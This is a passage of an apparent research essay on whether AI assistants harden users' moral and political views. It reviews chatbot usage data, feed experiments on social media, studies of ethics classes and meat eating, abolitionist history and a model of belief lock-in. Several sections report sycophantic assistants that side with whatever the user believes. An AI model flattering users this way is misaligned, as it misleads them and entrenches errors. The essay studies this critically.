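### What a pundit's followers get besides arguments

People who follow the same commentator share phrases, jokes and opponents, and repeating his arguments shows which side they are on. An essay that an AI assistant writes for one person to read alone doesn't connect him to a group in this way. If people want many of their political beliefs for the sake of belonging, as Williams thinks, an assistant supplies reasons for those beliefs but not the belonging that made them attractive.

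Usage data suggest that an audience matters. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.3 million chatbot conversations from three public collections. Opinion and argument made up 9.4% of users' political messages overall, but 25% in the collection of conversations that users had shared through public links. Users may have shared those conversations because they contained opinions, so the figures don't prove that an audience made people more opinionated.

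Pundits also supply arguments unprompted, so their followers see a new one every day, while a chatbot's user has to think to ask for one. Pundits seldom make the other side's case, but Conlon and Schwardmann's default assistant often did.

### Why the alternative decides the direction of the effect

The effect of using an assistant is the difference between what happens to a person who uses it and what would have happened to them otherwise. Tappin compares this to testing a drug, which can look beneficial against a placebo and useless against an existing treatment. The alternative can therefore change both the size and the direction of the effect.

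Suppose that after an evening with the assistant, the man is 65% sure that eating meat is acceptable. The table gives invented figures for how sure he would have been if he had spent the evening differently.

| What he would have done instead | How sure he would have been | Effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | +5 points |
| Searched the web | 65% | 0 |
| Watched a commentator who shares his view | 72% | −7 points |
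| Argued with his sister | 50% | +15 points |

The assistant behaves the same way in every row. If 80 of 100 men like him would otherwise have done nothing and 20 would have watched the commentator, the assistant raises their certainty by an average of 2.6 points. If those numbers are reversed, it lowers their certainty by an average of 4.6 points.

To know the effect on society, researchers would therefore need to know what chatbots are replacing. Tappin thinks good evidence on this is scarce and hard to collect. Website records miss what people do offline, and people's own reports can be unreliable. The alternatives also change as AI spreads, and Tappin points out that the friend someone would once have called may now be busy talking to a chatbot.

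### Chatbots against search engines and no help

The available experiments mostly measure knowledge. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey had Americans answer questions about crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google or with no help. People who used ChatGPT learned more than those with no help and about as much as those who used Google.

Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, found much the same with 1,147 people in Britain. Participants rated true and false claims about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, then researched two of the four topics with a chatbot or a search engine. Both methods increased belief in the true claims relative to the false ones by almost exactly the same amount. Participants also moved towards progressive positions on the topics they researched, about equally with either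 method.

It is harder for chatbots to improve on better sources. Tappin describes a 2026 review in which chatbots sometimes left people with less accurate beliefs about science than expert-written material did, and sometimes with equally or more accurate ones. Before California's November 2024 referendums, Ash, Galletta and Opocher compared a chatbot that drew on the state's official voter information with an ordinary digital voter guide. Voters who had the chatbot answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident.

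These results count against the idea that chatbots generally misinform people, but they are less informative about entrenchment. Luettgau and colleagues measured what they call extremism and found no difference between chatbot and search engine. However, their measure counted people who crossed the midpoint of the scale, so it would not have counted someone who went from mild to complete agreement.

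They also ran an experiment with 1,711 people, some of whom used a version of GPT-4o instructed to support whatever the user already believed. This version changed people's beliefs no differently from the ordinary one, which seems to conflict with Rathje and colleagues' finding that sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme. But the comparison relied on averages. An agreeable chatbot could make believers in a false claim surer of it and doubters more doubtful, and these changes would cancel out.

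None of these experiments made the most relevant comparison, which would test whether a one-sided essay from an assistant hardens a view more than a column by a commentator the person already follows. Researchers could give opponents of a meat tax the essay, the column, or neither, and then measure how much a good counterargument changes each group's views. Plain web search is also becoming a less useful comparison because search engines now put AI summaries above their results.

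### How often people bring politics and morals to a chatbot

Politics came up in 3.9% of the conversations Zu analysed, under a broad definition that includes help with government forms. Almost two-thirds of the political messages asked for information. In WildChat, the largest of the three collections, 3.3% of conversations were political, and users stated a position of their own in 8.2% of those, or about one in 370 of all WildChat conversations.

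This figure probably understates the opportunities for rationalization. A user who asks for an essay defending his view may not state the view himself, and writing tasks made up another 13% of political messages. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025 and do not represent all users. In Anthropic's more recent figures for Claude, nearly 6% of American conversations were about politics and social issues, and users delegated moral judgments in 2% of all conversations, which suggests somewhat more use of this kind.

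Counting people instead of conversations makes the habit look more common. In a survey by Luettgau and colleagues after the British election of July 2024, 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, said they had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. But only 9% of respondents listed chatbots among their sources of political information, while 54% listed television. On personal matters, United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* cites a 2026 Pew finding that 12% of American teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice.

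People also bring more opinions to chatbots when politics is tense. Zu found that after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Trump, American users became more likely to state a position in their political conversations, and those positions were more extreme. Zu found no similar change in other countries.

### Where the extra supply could matter

The argument from abundance is most convincing when applied to people who already follow partisan media and to the issues those media cover every day. An American who has listened to talk radio about abortion for years gains little from another essay on his side. If he spends an hour with an ordinary AI assistant instead of the radio, he may even hear more from the other side than usual.

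An assistant could add much more to the supply of rationalizations for people who have strong feelings but seldom read or watch anything political. The same goes for local disputes. No national commentator will explain why the council is wrong to close a particular street to cars, but an assistant will argue either side for residents.

The existing supply of rationalizations is probably thinnest for private conduct, but even there an assistant's effect depends on what the person would have done without it. Someone who would have brooded alone might have found his own excuses, and an assistant that raised the other person's point of view could improve on them. The risk is greater for a man who asks an assistant whether he drinks too much when he would otherwise have asked his wife.

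## What research on filter bubbles and social media predicts

Well before chatbots raised a similar worry, critics feared that Facebook and Twitter (now X) pushed people towards extremes by showing them little except opinions they already held. Researchers have since tested this on tens of thousands of real accounts. Their results can help predict what agreeable assistants might do, if the two technologies are similar in the relevant ways.

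### Bubbles, chambers and two kinds of polarization

In a *filter bubble*, software selects agreeable material for people, whereas in an *echo chamber* they select it themselves by choosing whom to follow and talk to. If the man who eats meat joins three barbecue groups on Facebook and unfollows his sister's vegetarian friends, he has built an echo chamber. If the software then stops showing him his sister's posts about farming because he never clicks on them, he is also in a filter bubble. Writers often use the terms interchangeably, partly because the two processes reinforce each other. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describe a suspected loop in which users engage with posts that match their politics, the algorithm counts this as success, and it shows them more such posts.

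Assistants can produce both filter bubbles and echo chambers. Sycophancy resembles a filter bubble because the assistant favors the user's views without being asked, while a rationalization on request is more like an echo chamber because the user chose it.

Polarization can also mean either disagreement about policy (*issue polarization*) or dislike of the other side (*affective polarization*). The man could keep the same opinion about meat and still come to despise vegetarians. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues measured affective polarization by asking how favourably people viewed each party's supporters and candidates, and how smart they thought its members were.

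### Showing people the other side

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, tested whether disrupting echo chambers on Twitter changes people's political views. They surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who visited the site at least three times a week, and offered a random selection of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and campaigners on the other side. Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative on a 7-point scale of policy views than Republicans who did not. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but that could be chance.

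Another estimate of the effect was 0.60 points, for Republicans who could answer every question about the messages. It is calculated as if the whole effect came from those 53 people, so it is too high if the messages also influenced people who read them less carefully.

Bail and colleagues' result conflicts with Guess and Coppock's finding that people on both sides move in the direction of the evidence they see, and it seems to be a reason against having assistants volunteer opposing arguments. But the messages came from prominent partisans, who tend to be more extreme than ordinary voters, and were not chosen to address any particular reader's beliefs. Bail and colleagues also could not tell whether people had reacted to opposing views or to seeing more political content.

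In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) encouraged Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets with different political leanings. News from the other side made people less negative about the opposing party, but Levy found no evidence that it changed their political opinions. He also found a sign of a filter bubble, which was that Facebook's algorithm showed people fewer posts from outlets that contradicted their politics, even when they subscribed to those outlets. For example, according to the American Economic Association, a liberal who subscribes to Fox News sees less of it than a liberal who subscribes to MSNBC sees of MSNBC.

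### Changing the feed

Academics working with Meta, Facebook's owner, ran the largest test of like-minded content around the 2020 American presidential election. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues first measured what active adult users in the United States saw, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. The rest came from sources that didn't clearly lean either way. Only 20.6% of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

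The researchers then reduced like-minded content for about half of 23,377 volunteers for three months. It made up 36.2% of what those volunteers saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The reduction had no detectable effect on any of the eight main measures, which included ideological extremity and affective polarization, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

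The experiment removed less political content than it might seem. The average participant saw 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, but only 6.9% of the median user's feed was political. At that rate, three or four of the removed posts were political. More of the replacement posts came from neutral sources than from opposing ones, and uncivil content fell from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw.

Other experiments in the same project removed reshared posts or put the newest posts first. Neither change affected political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from George Washington University, reports that people with the chronological feed saw more political and untrustworthy content, but less incivility on Facebook.

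A more recent experiment suggests that switching an algorithm off may be the wrong way to test its effect on political views. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the algorithm off did not change the views of people who had been using it, which matches the Meta results. But turning it on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 SD to the right. For instance, they became 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

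Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative activists, and some users started following them. Those users keep seeing the activists' posts after they switch the algorithm off, so the experiment finds no effect from switching it off, even though the algorithm had an effect earlier.

The finding depends on about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats as well as for Republicans and independents, so this was not a typical filter bubble. But Democrats' views hardly changed, so the gap between the parties on these issues may still have widened.

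### Quitting, and hiding the hostile posts

If feeds polarize people, leaving the platform should make them less polarized. Allcott and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 election. They paid some $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the others $25 to stay off for one. The extra five weeks had no detectable effect on issue polarization, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than 0.04 SD. Affective polarization fell by about 0.03 SD among users of each platform, but this could be due to chance.

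An earlier American experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, had found that quitting Facebook reduced issue polarization by 0.10 SD. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people encounter politics during a presidential election whether or not they use social media. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a study of France's 2022 presidential election, again found almost no effect on affective polarization. The study also pooled the results of such experiments, and the estimate was centred on zero. People who quit knew less about political news.

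In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues changed the tone of people's feeds instead of the political balance. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension for the study. A language model identified posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. About a tenth of the posts in participants' feeds qualified. For a week, the extension moved these posts far down some participants' feeds, and it added extra ones to other participants' feeds, drawn from their own political side.

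On a 100-point scale, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 points warmer towards the other party than a control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 points colder. The researchers equate each effect with about three years of rising partisan dislike in the United States. Given the margins of error, either effect could be close to zero, and the final survey came one day after the experiment, so the change may not have lasted. But nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

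With the same comparison, the deactivation result looks less like a clear zero. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so a fall of 0.03 SD would undo about a year and a half of growth. The effects of hiding hostile posts and leaving Facebook may therefore differ less than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest.

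### Claims to check against AI

Nyhan and colleagues concluded that the fear of online echo chambers, and the proposal to fix them by changing feeds, rested on largely untested assumptions. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, agreed that the Meta experiments showed the limits of changing feeds. The fears were stronger than the evidence justified, and the same could be true of fears about AI. The feed experiments do support more specific claims that researchers can compare with what assistants do.

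Most people saw a wider mix of content than critics supposed, although much of the variety came from neutral content. Only 32.2% of Facebook users got at least a quarter of their content from the other side. The closest measure for an assistant is the share of arguments in its replies that go against the user's leaning, which was 38% for Conlon and Schwardmann's default assistant. Arguments and posts aren't directly comparable, but someone who consults such an assistant about a decision probably meets more opposition than they would while scrolling.

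Large changes in exposure also produced small changes in opinion over weeks or months. Eight weeks of covert arguments about basic income from a chatbot had little effect, but a single open conversation about it had a much larger one. Research on feeds seems to be a good guide to how people's opinions respond to politics they encounter in passing, but a poor guide to how they respond to a conversation about a particular question.

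Finally, opinions and hostility often changed separately.

| What the researchers changed | Policy views | Feelings about the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Offered Republicans money to follow liberal accounts | 0.11 SD more conservative | Not reported |
| Nudged people to subscribe to opposing news outlets | No detectable change | Less negative |
| Cut like-minded content by a third | No detectable change | No detectable change |
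| Paid people to leave Facebook | No detectable change | Slightly less negative, possibly by chance |
| Hid or added hostile posts | Not reported | About 2 points warmer or colder out of 100 |
| Switched X's algorithm on | 0.12 SD more conservative | No detectable change |

No row shows a clear change in both. Similarly, Kim and colleagues' experiment with partisan chatbots changed how people felt about the parties but not their positions. Most studies of sycophancy have measured only positions and certainty, so they could have missed an effect on how people feel about their opponents.

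### How a chatbot differs from a feed

A feed can only rearrange what other people have posted. When Nyhan and colleagues demoted like-minded posts, neutral ones took much of their place, because people follow few accounts from the other side. The same shortage limits a filter bubble. If Facebook tried to show the man only defences of eating meat, it would soon run out and have to show him posts about other things. An assistant doesn't have this limit, because it can write him an entirely one-sided case. It can also answer his doubts as he reads, which a post can't do. Because he asked for the case, he will probably pay more attention to it than to anything he scrolls past. A conversation should therefore affect his opinion more than a feed does, in whichever direction the assistant argues.

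The effect on his feelings about vegetarians should be weaker. Social media shows people what their own side is angry about and how many others approve. In the experiment on X, showing people more hostile posts raised their anger by about 5 points out of 100 while they were scrolling, and hiding such posts lowered it by as much. An assistant can defend eating meat without insulting vegetarians, and no other users are there to approve if it does insult them. It would lose some of this advantage if it echoed an angry user's hostility.

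People also have to raise politics with a chatbot themselves, whereas a social media feed shows political posts to people who opened it to see family photographs. A chatbot could therefore have a larger effect per conversation than a feed has per visit and still change fewer people's views.

A social media feed adapts to each person's clicks, whereas approval training produces one model for everybody. That model tends to agree with users, but it has no information about a particular user until they type something. Memory reduces this difference. If a user once complains about preachy vegetarians and the assistant stores the remark, it may slant its answers for months, much as an account followed on impulse would keep filling the user's feed.

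John Burn-Murdoch argues that social media polarises people, while chatbots pull hardliners towards the centre. This contrast is more plausible for hostility than for opinions. Changes to social media feeds have mostly had little effect on opinions, so there may be less polarisation over policy for chatbots to reverse than he supposes.

### Effects too slow or too widespread to detect

People who still think social media polarizes societies can reasonably reply to the null results that experiments lasting a few weeks cannot detect slow effects. Nyhan and colleagues accept that their experiment could not capture the influence of years of earlier use. They also point out that, for ethical reasons, they only reduced like-minded content, and that increasing it might do more harm than reducing it does good.

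A short experiment could miss an effect that builds up over years. If Facebook caused all the growth in affective polarization, which is 0.021 SD a year, it would add about 0.002 SD in five weeks. The deactivation experiment had a margin of error of about 0.03 SD, so it could not have detected an effect that small. This calculation is not evidence that Facebook is to blame, and Facebook can't have caused all the growth since 1978, because it was founded in 2004.

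Some effects would not show up however long the experiment lasted. Allcott and colleagues note that if many people left Facebook at once, media outlets might change what they cover. Someone who leaves alone still reads newspapers whose journalists know which stories spread on social media. Facebook may therefore still strongly influence his opinions, and comparing him with people who stayed would not reveal this.

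The objection that short experiments can miss slow effects applies at least as strongly to AI as to social media, because most experiments on assistants measured people's views minutes after a conversation. The reassuring convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann found could fade or reverse over years of use, and so could the alarming hardening that Rathje and colleagues found. Slow effects that nobody has been able to measure are a reason to run longer studies, but they aren't evidence for either side.

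The objection about society-wide effects applies less directly to AI assistants. Politicians and journalists can see which posts spread and adjust what they say, but they can't see private conversations with a chatbot. Assistants could still influence people who never use them, since users bring the arguments they requested to public meetings, newspapers and social media. Comparing users with non-users would miss this influence, because both groups would encounter the arguments.

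Researchers can study the slow effects of AI more easily than they could study those of feeds. Experiments on a platform's features generally need the company's cooperation, which CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) says is rare. With AI, researchers can build their own chatbot on a commercial model, as Velez and colleagues did. The results from X suggest that they should start with people who are new to assistants, a group that will shrink each year, because long-time users may already have changed in ways that switching the assistant off would not undo. Researchers could give half of these newcomers an assistant with memory and half one without, and follow both groups, along with some people who use neither, for a year or more.

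## Whether arguments on request help moral dissenters or the majority

The fifth premise of the argument for entrenchment is that hardened views slow the correction of moral errors. This assumes that moral arguments can change what people think and do, because otherwise hardening would make no difference. The premise also leaves open whether, when a society is wrong about something, arguments on request could help the few people who have noticed or help everyone else dismiss them.

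### A class on the ethics of eating meat

Velez and colleagues changed opinions on basic income with a single open conversation, but people can change their survey answers without changing their behavior. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) looked at what people bought. The study included 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half of the students read a ten-page article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat from factory farms, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a short film. The rest did the same with the ethics of giving to charity.

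Two of the three researchers, Cokelet and Singer, a well-known advocate of vegetarianism, expected the first group to buy less meat. The third, Schwitzgebel, expected no detectable change, because he had found in earlier research that ethics professors behaved no better than other professors.

Schwitzgebel was wrong. Campus dining card receipts showed that the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied the ethics of eating meat, and stayed at 52% in the other group. In an anonymous questionnaire, 43% of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the second. The decline in purchases came from many students buying slightly less meat rather than a few giving it up.

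The evidence has gaps. The receipts covered only 495 students. The researchers also gave students $10 restaurant vouchers, and among those who used one, 10% in each group bought a meatless item. The class made no visible difference to those purchases, but two-thirds of the students never used their vouchers. Every teaching assistant who taught the meat class was a vegetarian, and agreement with the article ranged from 27% to 59% depending on the teacher, so some students may have followed the teacher more than the argument. Students' opinions were also only weakly correlated with their purchases (−0.13).

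The same researchers repeated the study in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), with teaching assistants whose diets varied. Among the 113 students whose receipts they obtained, meat fell from 51% to 42% of larger purchases. The paper also describes an experiment by Jalil and colleagues in which a lesson on climate and health reduced meat purchases from about 58% to 54%, but the effect faded over the academic year.

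Moral arguments can therefore change a daily habit, at least for some weeks, but they can also fail. The students in the charity group read an article by Singer against spending money on luxuries, and were afterwards less likely than the meat group to say they would avoid such spending. Both groups were also reading what their teachers had assigned, and outside a class nobody assigns such reading to people who eat meat.

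### Why the powerful reason badly about their own wrongs

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson doubts that argument alone corrects large moral errors, and her main evidence is the history of slavery. According to Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Anderson thinks that people with unaccountable power over others confuse what they want with what is right, and distort the facts or the principles to make their duties easier.

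One of Elizabeth Anderson's examples is Nicolas de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher who accepted that universal human rights ruled out slavery. He wanted to free slaves gradually, over decades, because he imagined that sudden freedom would lead to revenge and economic collapse. Yet he thought women should have equal rights at once. Anderson sees bias in this contrast, which she draws in a podcast interview, the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*.

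In the same interview, Anderson describes the "endless volumes" in which American slaveholders claimed that their slaves were better off than workers in the North. The best reply came from people's actions, since slaves kept escaping to the North and no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. She concludes that the people a practice wrongs must contest it themselves. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), she describes argument as one form of such contention, alongside lawsuits, protests and revolutions.

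Tam objects that British abolition, one of Anderson's central cases, doesn't fit. Slaves in the colonies took no equal or direct part in the campaign in Britain, which appealed largely to national honour. Many Britons had arguably long known that slavery was wrong but went along with what their society accepted. If so, hardened moral views were not the main obstacle, and the fifth premise overstates how much they matter. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the campaign's start in the late 1780s to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath, which suggests that good arguments can have little effect for a long time until circumstances favour them.

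Animals are another difficulty for Anderson's account. They can't organise a protest, but many countries have laws against cruelty to them, so people must sometimes correct a wrong without a challenge from its victims. In those cases, arguments presumably play a larger part.

### The case that assistants help dissenters

People who hold a common view can already find plenty of defences of it, so another essay adds little. An essay helps far more when the person asking for it has few allies, little schooling and no platform. Suppose a slaughterhouse worker who left school at fifteen comes to think that the way his plant kills pigs is wrong. He knows more about it than most people who write on the subject, but he has hardly written anything since school, and his colleagues don't want to hear about it. An assistant could help him turn what he has seen into a case that a regulator would read.

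This kind of help is important on Anderson's account, because she holds that the powerless must make claims that the powerful "cannot ignore or dismiss but must address in their own terms". An assistant can supply those terms and can draft a petition or a formal complaint as well as an essay.

Moral dissenters can lack an approved way to publish their arguments. In colonial Pennsylvania, the Quakers' Overseers of the Press evaluated everything that Quakers wrote before publication. Benjamin Lay, a former sailor who had seen slavery in Barbados, ignored the Overseers. In 1737 Benjamin Franklin published Lay's book attacking slave-keepers, which accused fellow Quakers of complicity, and in 1738 the Quakers disowned Lay, according to Bryn Mawr College's *Benjamin Lay*. John Woolman, who was more patient, drafted an essay against slavery in 1746, when he was 26, but did not submit it to the Overseers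 until 1754, according to Kaharas's *1754*. It was published that year.

Lay and Woolman already had arguments. Lay had written a long book, and Woolman had a finished draft for years. They lacked permission to publish and an audience willing to listen, which an assistant would not have given them. It might have helped their readers more, because a Quaker with private doubts about slavery could have asked for the case against it without the Overseers knowing, provided the model had learned from writing the Overseers had not approved.

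### The case that assistants help the majority

That Quaker would have had to ask, and most people never ask for arguments against something they take for granted. John Newton, who later wrote the hymn *Amazing Grace*, was deeply religious and captained slave ships without moral scruples about the trade. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he came to look back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. If he had had an AI assistant aboard, he presumably would not have asked it for arguments against the trade.

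An assistant that agrees with everyone also favours whichever view is already common, even though it treats both sides alike. Suppose 10% of people hold a new, correct moral view. Each year 5% of the others adopt it, and 1% of its holders give it up. The table shows how long the view takes to reach half the population if an assistant makes people on both sides more or less likely to change their minds.

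| Effect of the assistant on both rates | Years until half the population holds the new view |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| Halves them | 26 |
| Doubles them | 7 |

The new view can spread only if people change their minds, so hardening everyone equally favors the old one. In this example it delays reform by 13 years, and it would delay the spread of a bad new idea in the same way. Conlon and Schwardmann's default assistant weakened people's first inclinations, which would put it nearer the last row, but nobody has shown that ordinary assistants do the same to settled moral convictions.

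Assistants also give the majority quick replies to dissenters. With an assistant, a Quaker slaveholder could have had a courteous, well-organised answer to Lay's accusations the same day, without having to think about whether Lay was right. Dissenters can get replies just as fast, but they need them less because they have usually had to defend themselves many times already.

Chatbots' pull towards moderate views protects people from cranks, but it is a further risk for reformers because what counts as moderate depends on the time and place. When Condorcet wrote, gradual emancipation was a moderate position between slavery and immediate freedom. A chatbot that drew everyone towards that position would have softened some slaveholders' views, but it would also have led abolitionists to accept several more decades of slavery.

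### Telling a reformer from a crank

Lay's neighbours had some reason to think him a crank. HistoryNet reports that at one meeting he stabbed a book and spattered the people around him with red liquid, and that he later lived in a cave for 20 years. *Prize Goods*, a history of the boycott of goods made by slaves, contrasts the "eccentric" Lay with the "saintly" Woolman. But half a century after Lay's death, almost every Quaker family in Philadelphia had his picture, according to *Benjamin Lay (1681-1759) of Colchester, London, Barbadoes, Philadelphia*.

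An assistant would have done no better than the neighbours if it had learned what was reasonable from what they wrote. Anderson has looked for a test that doesn't assume our present views are right. In *Interview by Simon Cushing* (2014), she credits British abolitionists with inventing the social movement, with its local chapters, petitions and slogans, but accepts that movements can lead people away from the truth as well as towards it. She suggests asking whether a movement is "speaking truth to power", and so correcting the biases of the powerful. An assistant would find this test hard to apply, since most cranks believe they are doing this too.

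Perhaps an assistant doesn't need to tell reformers from cranks. Franklin could publish Benjamin Lay's book against slavery without deciding whether Lay was right, because readers would judge it. An assistant that writes an argument on request is in a similar position, as long as the argument reaches people who disagree with it. But an assistant that tells Lay he is right has made a judgment, and that judgment is worthless if the assistant tells every crank the same thing. It could instead write the case for either of them and add the strongest objection. Each would then learn what he has to answer, and the crank might find that he has no answer.

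This solution has two weaknesses. First, readers can't judge an argument if the person who asked for it never shows it to them. Second, readers may pay less attention when arguments are easy to produce. Anderson treats opposition from hundreds of thousands of organised people as strong evidence that a practice is unacceptable, and that evidence is surely strong partly because organising so many people is hard. If assistants let a dozen people send ten thousand different letters, officials may start to ignore all letters, including the one from the slaughterhouse worker.

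### When models learn from the people they advise

The analysis so far treats the assistant's views as fixed. But developers train new models on what people write and prefer, and people's opinions may already reflect what earlier models told them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop could leave a whole population confidently attached to a false or harmful belief. They call this *lock-in*, in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

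Their formal model has one assistant and many users, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user keeps receiving her own imperfect evidence. The assistant combines the users' beliefs and reports the result, and she treats its report as independent evidence. But the report already contains her own earlier belief, so she counts it twice. The assistant then learns her inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone. Lock-in on a false belief is certain if

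number of users × assistant's trust in each user × each user's trust in the assistant > 1

A trust of 1 means giving the other's belief as much weight as its stated confidence would justify, and 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight. When the product is above 1, confidence grows each time it goes round the loop, and early errors grow faster than the new evidence. With 100 users, trust only slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough to push the product above 1. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth.

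The low threshold is less alarming than it looks. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from humans work against lock-in. In their model, users never talk to one another and never realise that the assistant is repeating their own views. They also assume there is a true value that evidence can reveal, which moral questions may not have.

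Qiu and colleagues also describe a different danger from sycophancy, because their assistant tells everyone the same thing. They say that personalised assistants would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. But for that to happen with a single user, their formula requires at least one side to trust the other more than itself. A very sycophantic assistant might meet this condition by deferring to the user over its own information.

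The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each playing a person with an opinion. Another copy played an expert authority, which secretly drew its views from the group. They used four topics from r/ChangeMyView, including whether population decline will benefit future generations. On every topic, opinions converged to about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic they had started balanced, so the loop can create a majority as well as preserve one. However, the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence from outside, whereas real people might be more stubborn or better informed.

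Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat dataset and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of three dates when the service switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures indicated a loss of variety after version changes, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

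Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops happened. People might use a new version for different things. The study also measures which subjects people bring up, not what they think about them, so a thousand users who all wrote about abortion could count as less varied even if they disagreed completely. The study gives a reason to watch for lock-in, but it doesn't show that anyone's moral views have converged.

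### Observations that would favour either side

An experiment could test the two cases. Researchers would ask people with an unpopular moral view and little formal education to write to someone who disagrees, and give a random half of them an assistant to help. A random half of the readers would also have an assistant while they read. The result would favour the dissenters' case if help with writing won over more readers even when those readers had assistants, and the majority's case if the readers' assistants cancelled out the gain.

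Surveys could follow users and non-users for several years on a question where opinion is already moving, such as factory farming, and count how many people switch in each direction. Fewer switches in both directions among users would suggest the kind of delay in the table. To test for lock-in, a company could randomly keep some users on a model not trained on recent conversations and see whether their moral opinions remain more varied than other users'.

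Researchers could also test whether a model can make a moral case that its society rarely makes. They could train one only on writing from before 1730, leave out the few known attacks on slavery, and ask it for an essay making Woolman's case against slavery. A good essay would suggest that today's assistants can help reformers whose arguments are still rare. If the model could only repeat the usual defences of slavery, people with new moral ideas would probably still have to work out the arguments themselves.
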